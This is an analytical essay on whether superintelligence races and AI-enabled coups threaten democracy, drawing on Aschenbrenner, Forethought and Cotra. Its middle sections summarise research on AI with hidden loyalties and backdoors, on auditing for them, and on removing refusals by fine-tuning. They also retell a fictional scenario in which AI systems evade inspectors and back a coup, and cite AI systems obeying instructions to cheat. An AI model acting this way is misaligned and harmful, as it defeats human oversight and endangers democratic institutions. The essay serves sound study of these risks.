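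Thirty months is also much less than the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf War. To turn a three-month lead into a 20-year one, research would have to run 80 times faster than usual, and the leader would still have to build the weapons. At ten times the usual speed, the leader would need a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence.

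### Theft, diffusion and computing power

The example assumes the rival has to do its own research. If it stole the leader's AI system on the day the leader sped up, and had the chips to run it, the gap would disappear. If it stole that same system a month later, it would be ten months behind instead of thirty. Aschenbrenner accepts that theft could eliminate the American lead. He thinks Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories, and that someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. He therefore sees espionage as a reason for a government project, which could vet and monitor researchers in ways a company could not.

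Better security might make China more likely to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if spies can steal the project's results, China will keep pace, and if they cannot, China may attack before the project succeeds. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research would be extremely risky. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if China could see an intelligence explosion under way in the United States.

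Diffusion, the spread of technology from one country to others, would help a rival most if progress were gradual. Other countries could then copy each advance before the next one arrived, and a country might gain more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing it first. A sudden leap in capability would outpace ordinary copying, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that only such a leap is likely to give one country a decisive advantage.

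A shortage of chips, which AI researchers need to run experiments, could make the leap smaller. If it held the leader to three times the usual speed, its three-month lead would grow to only nine months. Unequal access to chips could instead widen the gap. If the Chinese project could reach only five times the usual speed, it would fall another five months behind every month.

Aschenbrenner did not assume that China would run short of chips or electricity. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which he thought the government could afford. He also noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Many who expect one country to dominate think AI would help overcome such shortages by designing better chips, but manufacturers would still have to produce them,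 and a new chip factory takes years to build.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the race, grant them, and ask what else follows. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race risks a war between great powers and a loss of control over the AI. They also argue that a race could end liberal democracy in the country that wins.

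The argument about democracy is that a system able to defeat the armed forces of any great power would also give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. Control would probably lie with very few people, such as a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and democracy's survival would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

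The project might avoid this by building a system that put the constitution above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. Designing such a system would take technical research, political thought and public debate. A race would leave little time for any of these and would require secrecy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even if the United States won, liberal democracy would probably not survive.

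This part of the argument depends on three premises and does not need the assumption about rational governments. The first premise, that an advantage over foreign armies is also an advantage at home, is likely to be true of superintelligence, which could do police and administrative work as well as fight. The second is that a few people could use the system without anyone else's help. Katzke and Futerman largely assume this and do not examine how a project might divide control between several institutions. The third, that a race leaves no time to build new checks, is weaker if the United States has a long lead, but supporters of the project who say the race is very close cannot also count on having plenty of time.

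### How a supporter would answer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the country guards against this with laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. He would extend the same system to superintelligence. Congress would know about the project, whereas most members didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and the Senate would confirm its key officials. Allied countries would provide another check, modeled on the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised not to use nuclear weapons against third parties without each other's consent.

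Aschenbrenner thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse, because the head of one could use it to overthrow the government. He adds in a footnote that this would not even require the employees' help, since AI would already have replaced most of them. The footnote weakens his case for a government project. If the project also automated its staff, and the army automated its soldiers, a president might not need the officers whose refusal is supposed to protect the constitution. Aschenbrenner recognizes how obedient machines would help a Chinese dictator, but he does not explain why they would be less useful to an American president seeking the same power.

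A supporter could repair the argument by dividing control. The project could be required to get approval from the president, Congress and a court before using the system for certain purposes, and independent engineers could check that the system refused orders without the required approval. These safeguards would have to be in place before the system became powerful enough for its controllers to ignore them. Senate confirmation would not be enough, because it gives senators a say over who joins the project but little power over what those people do afterwards.

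Supporters can also accept that a project might endanger American democracy and still prefer that risk to Chinese domination. This is a strong reply if one of the two countries is bound to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman respond that both countries could agree not to build it.

### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Many people instead think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

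They give an example with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, on the reading of their table that matches their definition. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. The expected payoffs are then

holding back: 10p

racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9 (about 11 per cent). With payoffs like these, a country would not need to be very confident in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could work even with imperfect inspections.

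However, the result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being left behind, which implies that a country that holds back while its rival builds superintelligence is only slightly worse off than in a race. A supporter of racing would choose a much lower number. If being left behind is worth −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is better only when p is above about 93 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might be nearly as bad as defeat, since it could lead to war or loss of control. But in one of their own examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if America does not. They accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would build it in that case.

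The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI because it would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will make widely available hardware sufficient for such a project. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would eventually have to cover other countries.

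Aschenbrenner objects that countries would have too much to gain by cheating on an agreement. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building a few more. If a lead of months on superintelligence were enough for a decisive advantage, a country that broke an agreement might secure it before the other could respond. A faster take-off would make this objection more serious.

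### One project or several

A government could pay for AI research, protect it from spies and regulate it without merging the AI companies. Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single project with several competing ones.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. It would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might give spies more people and buildings to target than the separate companies had. The government could protect several companies instead, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect AI systems from less capable thieves, but is unsure whether it would stop China, which would have a stronger reason to steal them.

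Merging the companies would reduce racing between them. The benefit might be small if regulation could achieve much the same. Competition also sometimes improves safety, for example when companies look for faults in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its computing power, and so be able to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But bureaucracy might delay the project, China might merge its own companies in response, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

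Forethought sees the loss of checks as the greatest danger. Competing companies employ experts who can recognise wrongdoing at a rival, and the companies have a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems, which gives the public technology close to what insiders use. A single project could keep its best system to itself and would work much more closely with the president. Its staff might also find it easier to give the system a secret loyalty to one person, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect it.

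The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or ban the project from lobbying politicians. But these rules would last only as long as the government was willing to keep them, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

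Having several projects would protect democracy less in a fast take-off than it does now, because a small lead between companies could also grow quickly. If a company was three months ahead of its American competitors when its research sped up tenfold, it would soon be thirty months ahead, and their engineers might no longer understand its systems well enough to expose wrongdoing. Competition would remain a check only if the companies stayed close in capability or the law let outsiders examine the leader's systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government after a large intelligence explosion. It also considers the possibility that progress soon meets bottlenecks and competitors catch up.

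### Whether China is racing

The argument for a national project is much weaker if China is not trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to do so. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour that suggests it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees them as essential to national security.

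China's official policy gives this view some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, which a country can do without trying to build superintelligence first.

Other evidence suggests that China may be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, among the firms that explicitly aim to build it, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. Chinese leaders might also hide their intentions, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "in public".

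The ambitions of Chinese companies do not prove that their government has joined a race, any more than OpenAI's ambitions prove that Washington has started a national project. A secret state programme is a more serious possibility, but the largest data centres are hard to hide, so the fact that no state programme on that scale is visible is some evidence that none exists. Aschenbrenner's case does not require China to be racing already, because he predicted in 2024 that its leaders would make an enormous effort once they understood what AGI could do.

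An American project might bring about the Chinese effort Aschenbrenner feared. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. They also doubt that Washington would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, and point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. They want both countries to work together on safety research and share ways of keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

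## The scenario of a coup carried out with AI

Walters could lock away Nixon's list because Nixon needed the tax agency's staff to audit the people on it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Forethought institute, examines what might happen if a leader needed almost nobody's help. It argues that a very small group, perhaps a single person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. Such a coup could be carried out by people outside the government or by a sitting president who escapes the legal limits on the office.

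Tom Davidson researched take-off speeds and has more recently studied coups, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The two subjects are connected because a faster take-off widens the gap between the people who control the best systems and everyone who might have to stop them.

### Why coups have needed willing people

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers in a coup want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting their colleagues. A coup therefore succeeds when enough of them believe that it will, so the plotters depend on the decisions of many people they have never met.

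Elected leaders who take over from within also depend on other people. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and within about three hours 190 legislators had entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

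Hadshar argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours podcast that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all require the cooperation of many people, which limits how extreme a project can be. She expects AI to remove this limit. Today, even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into labour, because people have particular skills, object to certain tasks and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. AI systems could do almost any kind of work, and their owner could make more of them as long as there were chips to run them on.

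Each person who takes part in a plot might warn a judge or a journalist, so a plot staffed entirely by machines has fewer people who could expose it. AI could probably replace officials who refuse to take part sooner than it could replace soldiers, because much of officials' work already happens on computers. Replacing soldiers requires robots, which armies would first have to buy in large numbers.

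### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

The first risk factor that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is a workforce of AI systems that openly serve one person. Soldiers and civil servants have superiors, but their oaths, professional standards, families and opinions can lead them to refuse orders. A head of state who replaced them with AI could have the new systems built to follow only his instructions. He could do this openly, defending each replacement as cheaper, faster or necessary to keep up with a foreign rival.

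Because the change is visible, a legislature could forbid it. But it might have to do so early, while the systems were doing dull administrative work and the danger looked remote. By the time AI was running police units, the president might already be able to ignore a new law.

If Singh is right about how soldiers behave, a leader could carry out a coup without automating most of the army. Soldiers trying to predict which side will win would know that some of the units against them could not hesitate or change sides, and they might conclude that the outcome was settled. The same reasoning could work against a plotter if someone defending the constitution controlled the automated units.

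### Hidden loyalties

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly serves someone else. It gives leaders of AI companies and projects a route to a coup that the first factor does not. They have no authority over the army, but they may build the systems it buys. If those systems passed the army's tests and later obeyed their maker, the maker would not need the support of any officers.

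Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, one generation could also build such loyalties into the next, and few human engineers would be able to notice.

Researchers have trained simpler hidden behaviours into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make every size of model they tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest model was about twenty times the size of the smallest.

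Both experiments involved a fixed response to a fixed cue. A political loyalty would be harder to build, because the system would have to behave normally for months or years, recognise when the person it secretly served needed it, and avoid detection by people looking for such loyalties. Today's systems may not be capable of this. But the experiments do show that a model's ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do in unusual circumstances, such as a coup.

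### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

The third risk factor is that a few people may have exclusive access to capabilities such as superhuman skill in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computer networks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, many people believe that within a decade the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than humans. An official with sole use of such a workforce could prepare for every move an opponent might make, while courts and journalists had to rely on their own thinking or on weaker systems.

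The danger of a coup is greatest if other developers are slow to catch up. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, considers Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds large numbers of weaknesses in software. The post predicts that competitors will soon match the model's abilities and that openly available models eventually will too, which would end exclusive access to them. But it also warns that the smallest group able to cause serious political disruption would shrink, since attacks on important digital systems would take less time and expertise.

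A group that can shut down a government's computers still cannot run the country, collect its taxes or make its police obey. Wide access to offensive tools may therefore make disorder more likely without making a lasting seizure of power much easier, unless someone with troops or an AI workforce is ready to exploit the disorder.

### Project Prometheus

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use a short fictional story about an American programme called Project Prometheus to show how the risk factors could combine. The government puts all frontier AI development and its computing power under one authority, and gives the project's head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. When the project builds AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with systems that obey only him.

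As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse it. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does so, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside bodies inspect the systems and find nothing, because the project is far more capable than any of them. The armed forces then acquire large numbers of drones, vehicles and communications networks from the project. When the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot override the machines.

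Reeves does not set out to be a dictator, and at first he distrusts the military for reasons many people would share. He also does not have to break any law to dismiss his researchers. That early step matters most because his staff could have refused to build the hidden loyalty, or reported it.

The story is an illustration, and its ending requires several institutions to fail. The government has only one supplier, no second person has to approve what Reeves does with the project's systems, the inspectors have no independent AI of comparable ability, and the army deploys weapons it cannot switch off. Ordinary procurement rules would prevent some of these failures. A real army would also take years to replace its equipment, though it might hurry if it believed a rival was doing the same. The single national project that Aschenbrenner favours would, by design, leave the government with one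 supplier. It might also bring secrecy, which makes the other failures harder to correct.

### An estimate from November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The name nonplus is a username on the LessWrong forum, where the post appeared on 26 November as a link to Forethought's newsletter. The estimate is the author's personal probability, not an agreed Forethought forecast.

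The 23 per cent estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and developers having solved alignment. If there were a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, the probability from these routes would be about 11 or 12 per cent. A full estimate would also include any chance of power concentration if either condition fails.

Most of that probability comes from heads of government. In one of the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent. nonplus attributes this mainly to the company's own government, which would probably notice the growing threat and could step in. That explanation fits a company acting alone, so the 8 per cent presumably excludes the partnership with an elected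 leader.

A partnership with a president would remove an AI company's main obstacle to a coup, because a president controls the police and the army and can present an order as lawful. The company has AI systems that could replace anyone who refused the order. Courts, legislators and the company's own engineers could still obstruct the coup. An autocrat faces fewer domestic obstacles, but would first have to overtake countries that currently have better chips, and then dominate them.

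The 23 per cent figure is both too broad and too narrow to be a forecast of coups. It would cover an existing autocrat who came to control the world without staging a coup, and it would leave out a general who used AI to overthrow a single government, unless his group went on to control humanity's future.

The numbers are mostly judgement, since the author combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose a mistake, but it can also magnify small differences of opinion. Suppose a plotter must overcome five obstacles in turn. A 60 per cent chance of overcoming each one gives the plotter about an 8 per cent chance of success, while an 80 per cent chance gives about 33 per cent. Few people could say which of those inputs was right for an event that has never happened. The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide.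 The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages, because it depends on an argument about who already has power.

### Does superintelligence end liberal democracy by default?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that aligned superintelligence would end liberal democracy "by strong default", whichever country built it. Liberal democracy relies on a balance in which no bad actor can do too much damage. Dickens thinks whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so the balance would disappear and democracy would survive only if that person allowed it.

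He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the system defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand the system over, the agency refuses, and Congress has even fewer ways to enforce its order than the president had.

The example assumes that the system will obey the head of the programme against the president, Congress and the law. A superintelligence does not have to be built that way. Someone would have to give it that loyalty, or set up its controls so that one person's instructions were enough, while others could still object. Dickens's default is therefore partly a prediction that nobody will make better arrangements in time. That is a reasonable fear during a race, but it depends on how institutions act and could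 turn out wrong even if he is right about what superintelligence can do.

To support the claim that superintelligence could defeat any army, Dickens refers to arguments about a misaligned AI that turns against humanity. Those arguments usually give the AI a long time to prepare unnoticed. A human plotter might have as long, but the police could arrest him during that time, and his data centres would depend on other people for electricity, maintenance and protection. The state would have a year to notice the plot if superintelligence needed a year to build weapons and robots, but almost no time if superintelligence could disable an army by hacking within days.

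Dickens allows two exceptions. In the first, AI improves slowly, many people control it at every step, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the one before. This last condition depends on how many copies each side can run as well as how capable each copy is. Suppose the world's computers can run 100 copies of the old system, one copy of the new system is as effective as five old ones, and the new system's owner has a tenth of the computing power. The owner then has the equivalent of 50 old copies, fewer than the 90 that everyone else can run. If each new copy were worth 50 old ones, the owner would have the equivalent of 500 and would win easily.

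He doubts that this exception will apply. The most advanced systems need supercomputers, each generation costs more, developers have commercial reasons to keep control, and wider access makes accidents and misuse more likely. The leading companies are also trying to make AI improve itself as fast as possible. These are good reasons not to count on slow progress, but they do not make a fast take-off the default, because nobody knows whether AI research would keep accelerating once AI did all of it.

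In the second exception, the superintelligence itself protects liberal democracy and refuses any order that would violate people's civil liberties. Dickens sees serious drawbacks in this. The system would have to resist attempts to change its commitment to democracy, so its makers could not correct a mistake in how they had defined it. Laws would also have to require the makers to open the training process to inspection, and those laws would have to be working before the system became too powerful to inspect. The experiments on refusals described below examine whether existing AI systems offer a version of this exception with fewer drawbacks.

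### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how a private company might become the danger. She argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, whether by repairing software, detecting fraud or stopping drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI.

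Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability for the past couple of years, so a customer who distrusts one can turn to another. In a fast take-off, the growing lead described in the previous section could make the leader's systems vastly better than the rest. No other system would then be good enough to check them, and the public might have to rely on the leader's own systems (Claude, in Cotra's example) for protection against them.

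She thinks the company could use this position in two ways. It could train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the government, which would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A company attempting a coup would start from a weak position. No company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours, and none has an army. Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a de facto world government than a national or international project, because the company's own government has much greater physical power and can monitor it. That government can also prosecute the company's executives, take over its data centres and cut off its supply of chips.

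These powers work only if the government understands what the company has and acts in time. A government would probably notice a private army, but it might not notice that a model used only inside the company had become far more capable than anything on sale. It would also have little reason to distrust a product that passed its tests and worked well. Cotra's first possibility is therefore the more serious one, because a government that used the company's AI to run its police could lose the means to restrain the company.

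A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or wholly, and give the executive branch control over how the systems behave. On that view, the state's power to restrain a company does not protect democracy, because a president could use the same power to take control of the company's systems. This fits the November estimate, in which heads of government account for most of the risk. It also means that a law aimed only at ambitious company chief executives could make matters worse.

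### Rival systems and slower progress

If several companies or agencies had AI of similar strength, the others could use theirs to detect and resist a plotter's systems. This is the best reason to doubt that one person could take over quickly. The leading companies' systems are currently similar in strength, which supports this argument.

The balance could fail even if no developer pulled far ahead. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. If those methods produced badly misaligned AI in both the American and the Chinese armed forces, the two sets of systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. A tie between several companies also tightens the race and leaves each less time to make its systems safe, and Cotra doubts that anyone could engineer such a tie precisely. Rival systems protect a constitution only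 if some of the people who control them are willing to defend it, so two companies that both support a president would do little to check him.

Slower progress would give institutions time to anticipate threats, but Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In the scenario she described to Qureshi, the United States still holds elections. Parties choose their candidates with help from large technology companies' AI systems, which favour people who approve of those companies. Candidates compete to offer voters the most generous payments. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. She expects this route to involve propaganda and deals more than robot armies.

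This scenario involves no act as clear as sending troops to a parliament, so soldiers and officials have no single order to refuse. But it requires voters, journalists and rival parties to miss or tolerate the change for years, and Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from it and so has a reason to prevent it. She worries more about powerful people deliberately exploiting the changes, which she thinks they probably will do, than about the changes happening by themselves.

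She also gives two reasons why such a regime might last longer than earlier dictatorships. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union had to compete with better-run countries. A single world power would have no such rivals. If several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory and resources, though she is not sure this will be technically possible.

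### Rules and shared access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects and governments to agree on rules for the legitimate use of AI before anyone has the power to ignore them. Such rules are easiest to pass while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them. They would apply to the heads of those projects and governments as well as their subordinates. A state might require, for example, that AI systems doing public work follow the law rather than the wishes of any one official, and that no single person be able to direct a large AI workforce without others seeing the instructions.

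Cotra suggests two legal duties for AI companies. The first is to offer for sale any model that the company uses internally, which would stop it from keeping its best systems secret. The second is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly have them trained otherwise. Someone would have to enforce these duties, and Cotra thinks a third party would have to verify that companies comply with both.

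The duty to sell would reduce exclusive access, but it would also give anyone who could pay access to dangerous skills, such as finding weaknesses in software. Sharing the best systems among several public bodies would be safer. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving multiple groups access and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier, so that one company's product with a hidden loyalty would not control the whole state. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI, so that a court or a congressional committee could check an agency's claims.

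A committee running one copy of a model cannot keep up with a president's office running a million, so sharing between the branches of government would have to include computing power and people who know how to use it, as well as access to the model. Shared tools can also help the wrong people. Hadshar notes that software for coordinating citizens would help plotters coordinate.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

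An audit for hidden loyalties examines a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed to find it.

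Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to AI investigators. A single investigation found the answer 13 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when another system pooled the results of many investigations. Automated auditing could be very important if AI companies produce more models than human experts can examine, but at these rates it would fail more than half the time.

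*AuditBench* (2026) comes closest to testing for a political loyalty. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to particular countries. None of the models disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An AI investigator did best when a second model helped it generate varied questions. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and was harder in models they had trained more carefully to conceal it.

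These experiments favour the auditors, who knew or suspected that there was something to find, and the people who hid it had no superhuman help. In Project Prometheus, the inspectors fail because the project's AI is far better at hiding than theirs is at searching. Auditors should therefore examine each generation of AI before it designs the next, and they will need access to the training data, which the fourth team lacked.

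Audits could also make it easier for a government to seize power. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might plant a hidden loyalty of its own so that it could switch off its systems if a government used them in a coup. An audit that removed such loyalties would remove this protection, just as government oversight of AI laboratories could prevent a coup by a company but make one by the government easier. Her example is a weak argument for allowing secret controls, because a public rule could give several bodies the same power to shut a system down without anyone having to trust the company's intentions.

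### Teaching AI to refuse

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused to take part in a coup, perhaps the systems could refuse instead. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A short list of things Claude must never do includes helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

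Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by asking whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment. These tests work well for an order to arrest members of a parliament, but less well when a plotter divides a coup into small tasks that look like ordinary administration, or when both sides in a constitutional crisis claim to be defending the law.

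Experiments on smaller misdeeds suggest that AI systems are more willing than people to follow dishonest instructions. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In some of them, one person instructed another person or an AI system to report the result of a die roll, with higher numbers earning more money. When the instruction was to cheat completely, the AI systems usually complied and the people usually did not. Explicitly telling the systems not to cheat on that task reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and lying about a die roll is far less serious than helping with a coup, which developers train their models much harder to refuse. Still, the experiments measured people's willingness to refuse a dishonest instruction, which would be lost when a machine takes over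 an official's job.

Another advantage of human refusal is that soldiers decide separately, as those sent to the Korean parliament did, so a plotter has to worry about all of them. Copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a false story that persuades one copy may persuade them all. If the model is sound, though, every copy refuses and the plot fails at once, which no one could expect from an army.

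The larger weakness is that anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company can detect customers who try this, but a chief executive or a government that has the model itself is much harder to stop.

Dickens's solution is a system that nobody can change. Anthropic instead allows Claude to refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but asks it not to deceive the people responsible for it or sabotage their attempts to correct or retrain it. This allows mistakes to be corrected, but it also means that the protection against a coup depends on how well training is controlled. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to how a model handles orders to help with a coup would strengthen that protection more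 than adding to Claude's constitution.

The constitution also covers only the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Armies and intelligence agencies are the customers most likely to want specialised models, and they may object when a supplier tries to keep the right to refuse, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon showed.

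## The forecast that automation removes the need for citizens

In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicted that democracy would probably recede within several centuries. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, at roughly the same time as industrialisation. Garfinkel suspected that industrial economies had given the powerful reasons to share power, and that automation would remove those reasons.

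He held this view tentatively. He first gave an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years, assuming that at least a million people still existed and largely governed themselves. After readers objected, he lowered it to 65 per cent and described the number as mostly made up. He based the forecast mainly on how rare democracy has been in history, and less on AI. He found the economic theories less clear, and acknowledged that the stories in which automation harms democracy might be "speculative nonsense".

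Democracy is unusual among all the states that have ever existed, but not among industrial ones. Some anthropologists also think that people lived in fairly egalitarian bands for most of human history, though others dispute this. The share of past societies that were democratic is therefore weak evidence for or against the forecast. Whether the forecast is right depends mainly on why democracy spread.

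### Why an elite would share power

Garfinkel took his explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Their *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005) argues that most citizens want democracy and elites oppose it, because it transfers power and resources from the elite to everyone else. A dictatorship is unstable when citizens can threaten disorder or revolution. The elite could promise them money, but it could break the promise once the threat had passed. Giving people the vote is more convincing, because it lets them make the later decisions themselves. An elite therefore concedes the vote when repression would be worse for it than redistribution.

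Suppose an elite expects voters to take 30 units of its income, while repression would cost it 40 in soldiers' pay, strikes and lost trade. It concedes. Automation then cuts the cost of repression to 10, because machines do the policing and strikes no longer stop production. It also raises the redistribution that people demand to 60, because many of them have lost their wages. The elite now represses. In this example, either change would have been enough on its own:

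| | Voters would take 30 | Voters would take 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Repression costs 40 | Elite concedes | Elite represses |
| Repression costs 10 | Elite represses | Elite represses |

Industrialisation had the opposite effect, giving elites less to fear from democracy and making repression harder. Landowners feared poor voters because land is easy to divide and cannot be moved abroad. Industrialists had less to fear because breaking up a factory destroys much of its value, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from tax-funded schools, since they needed educated workers. Repression became harder as workers gathered in cities and states came to rely on mass armies.

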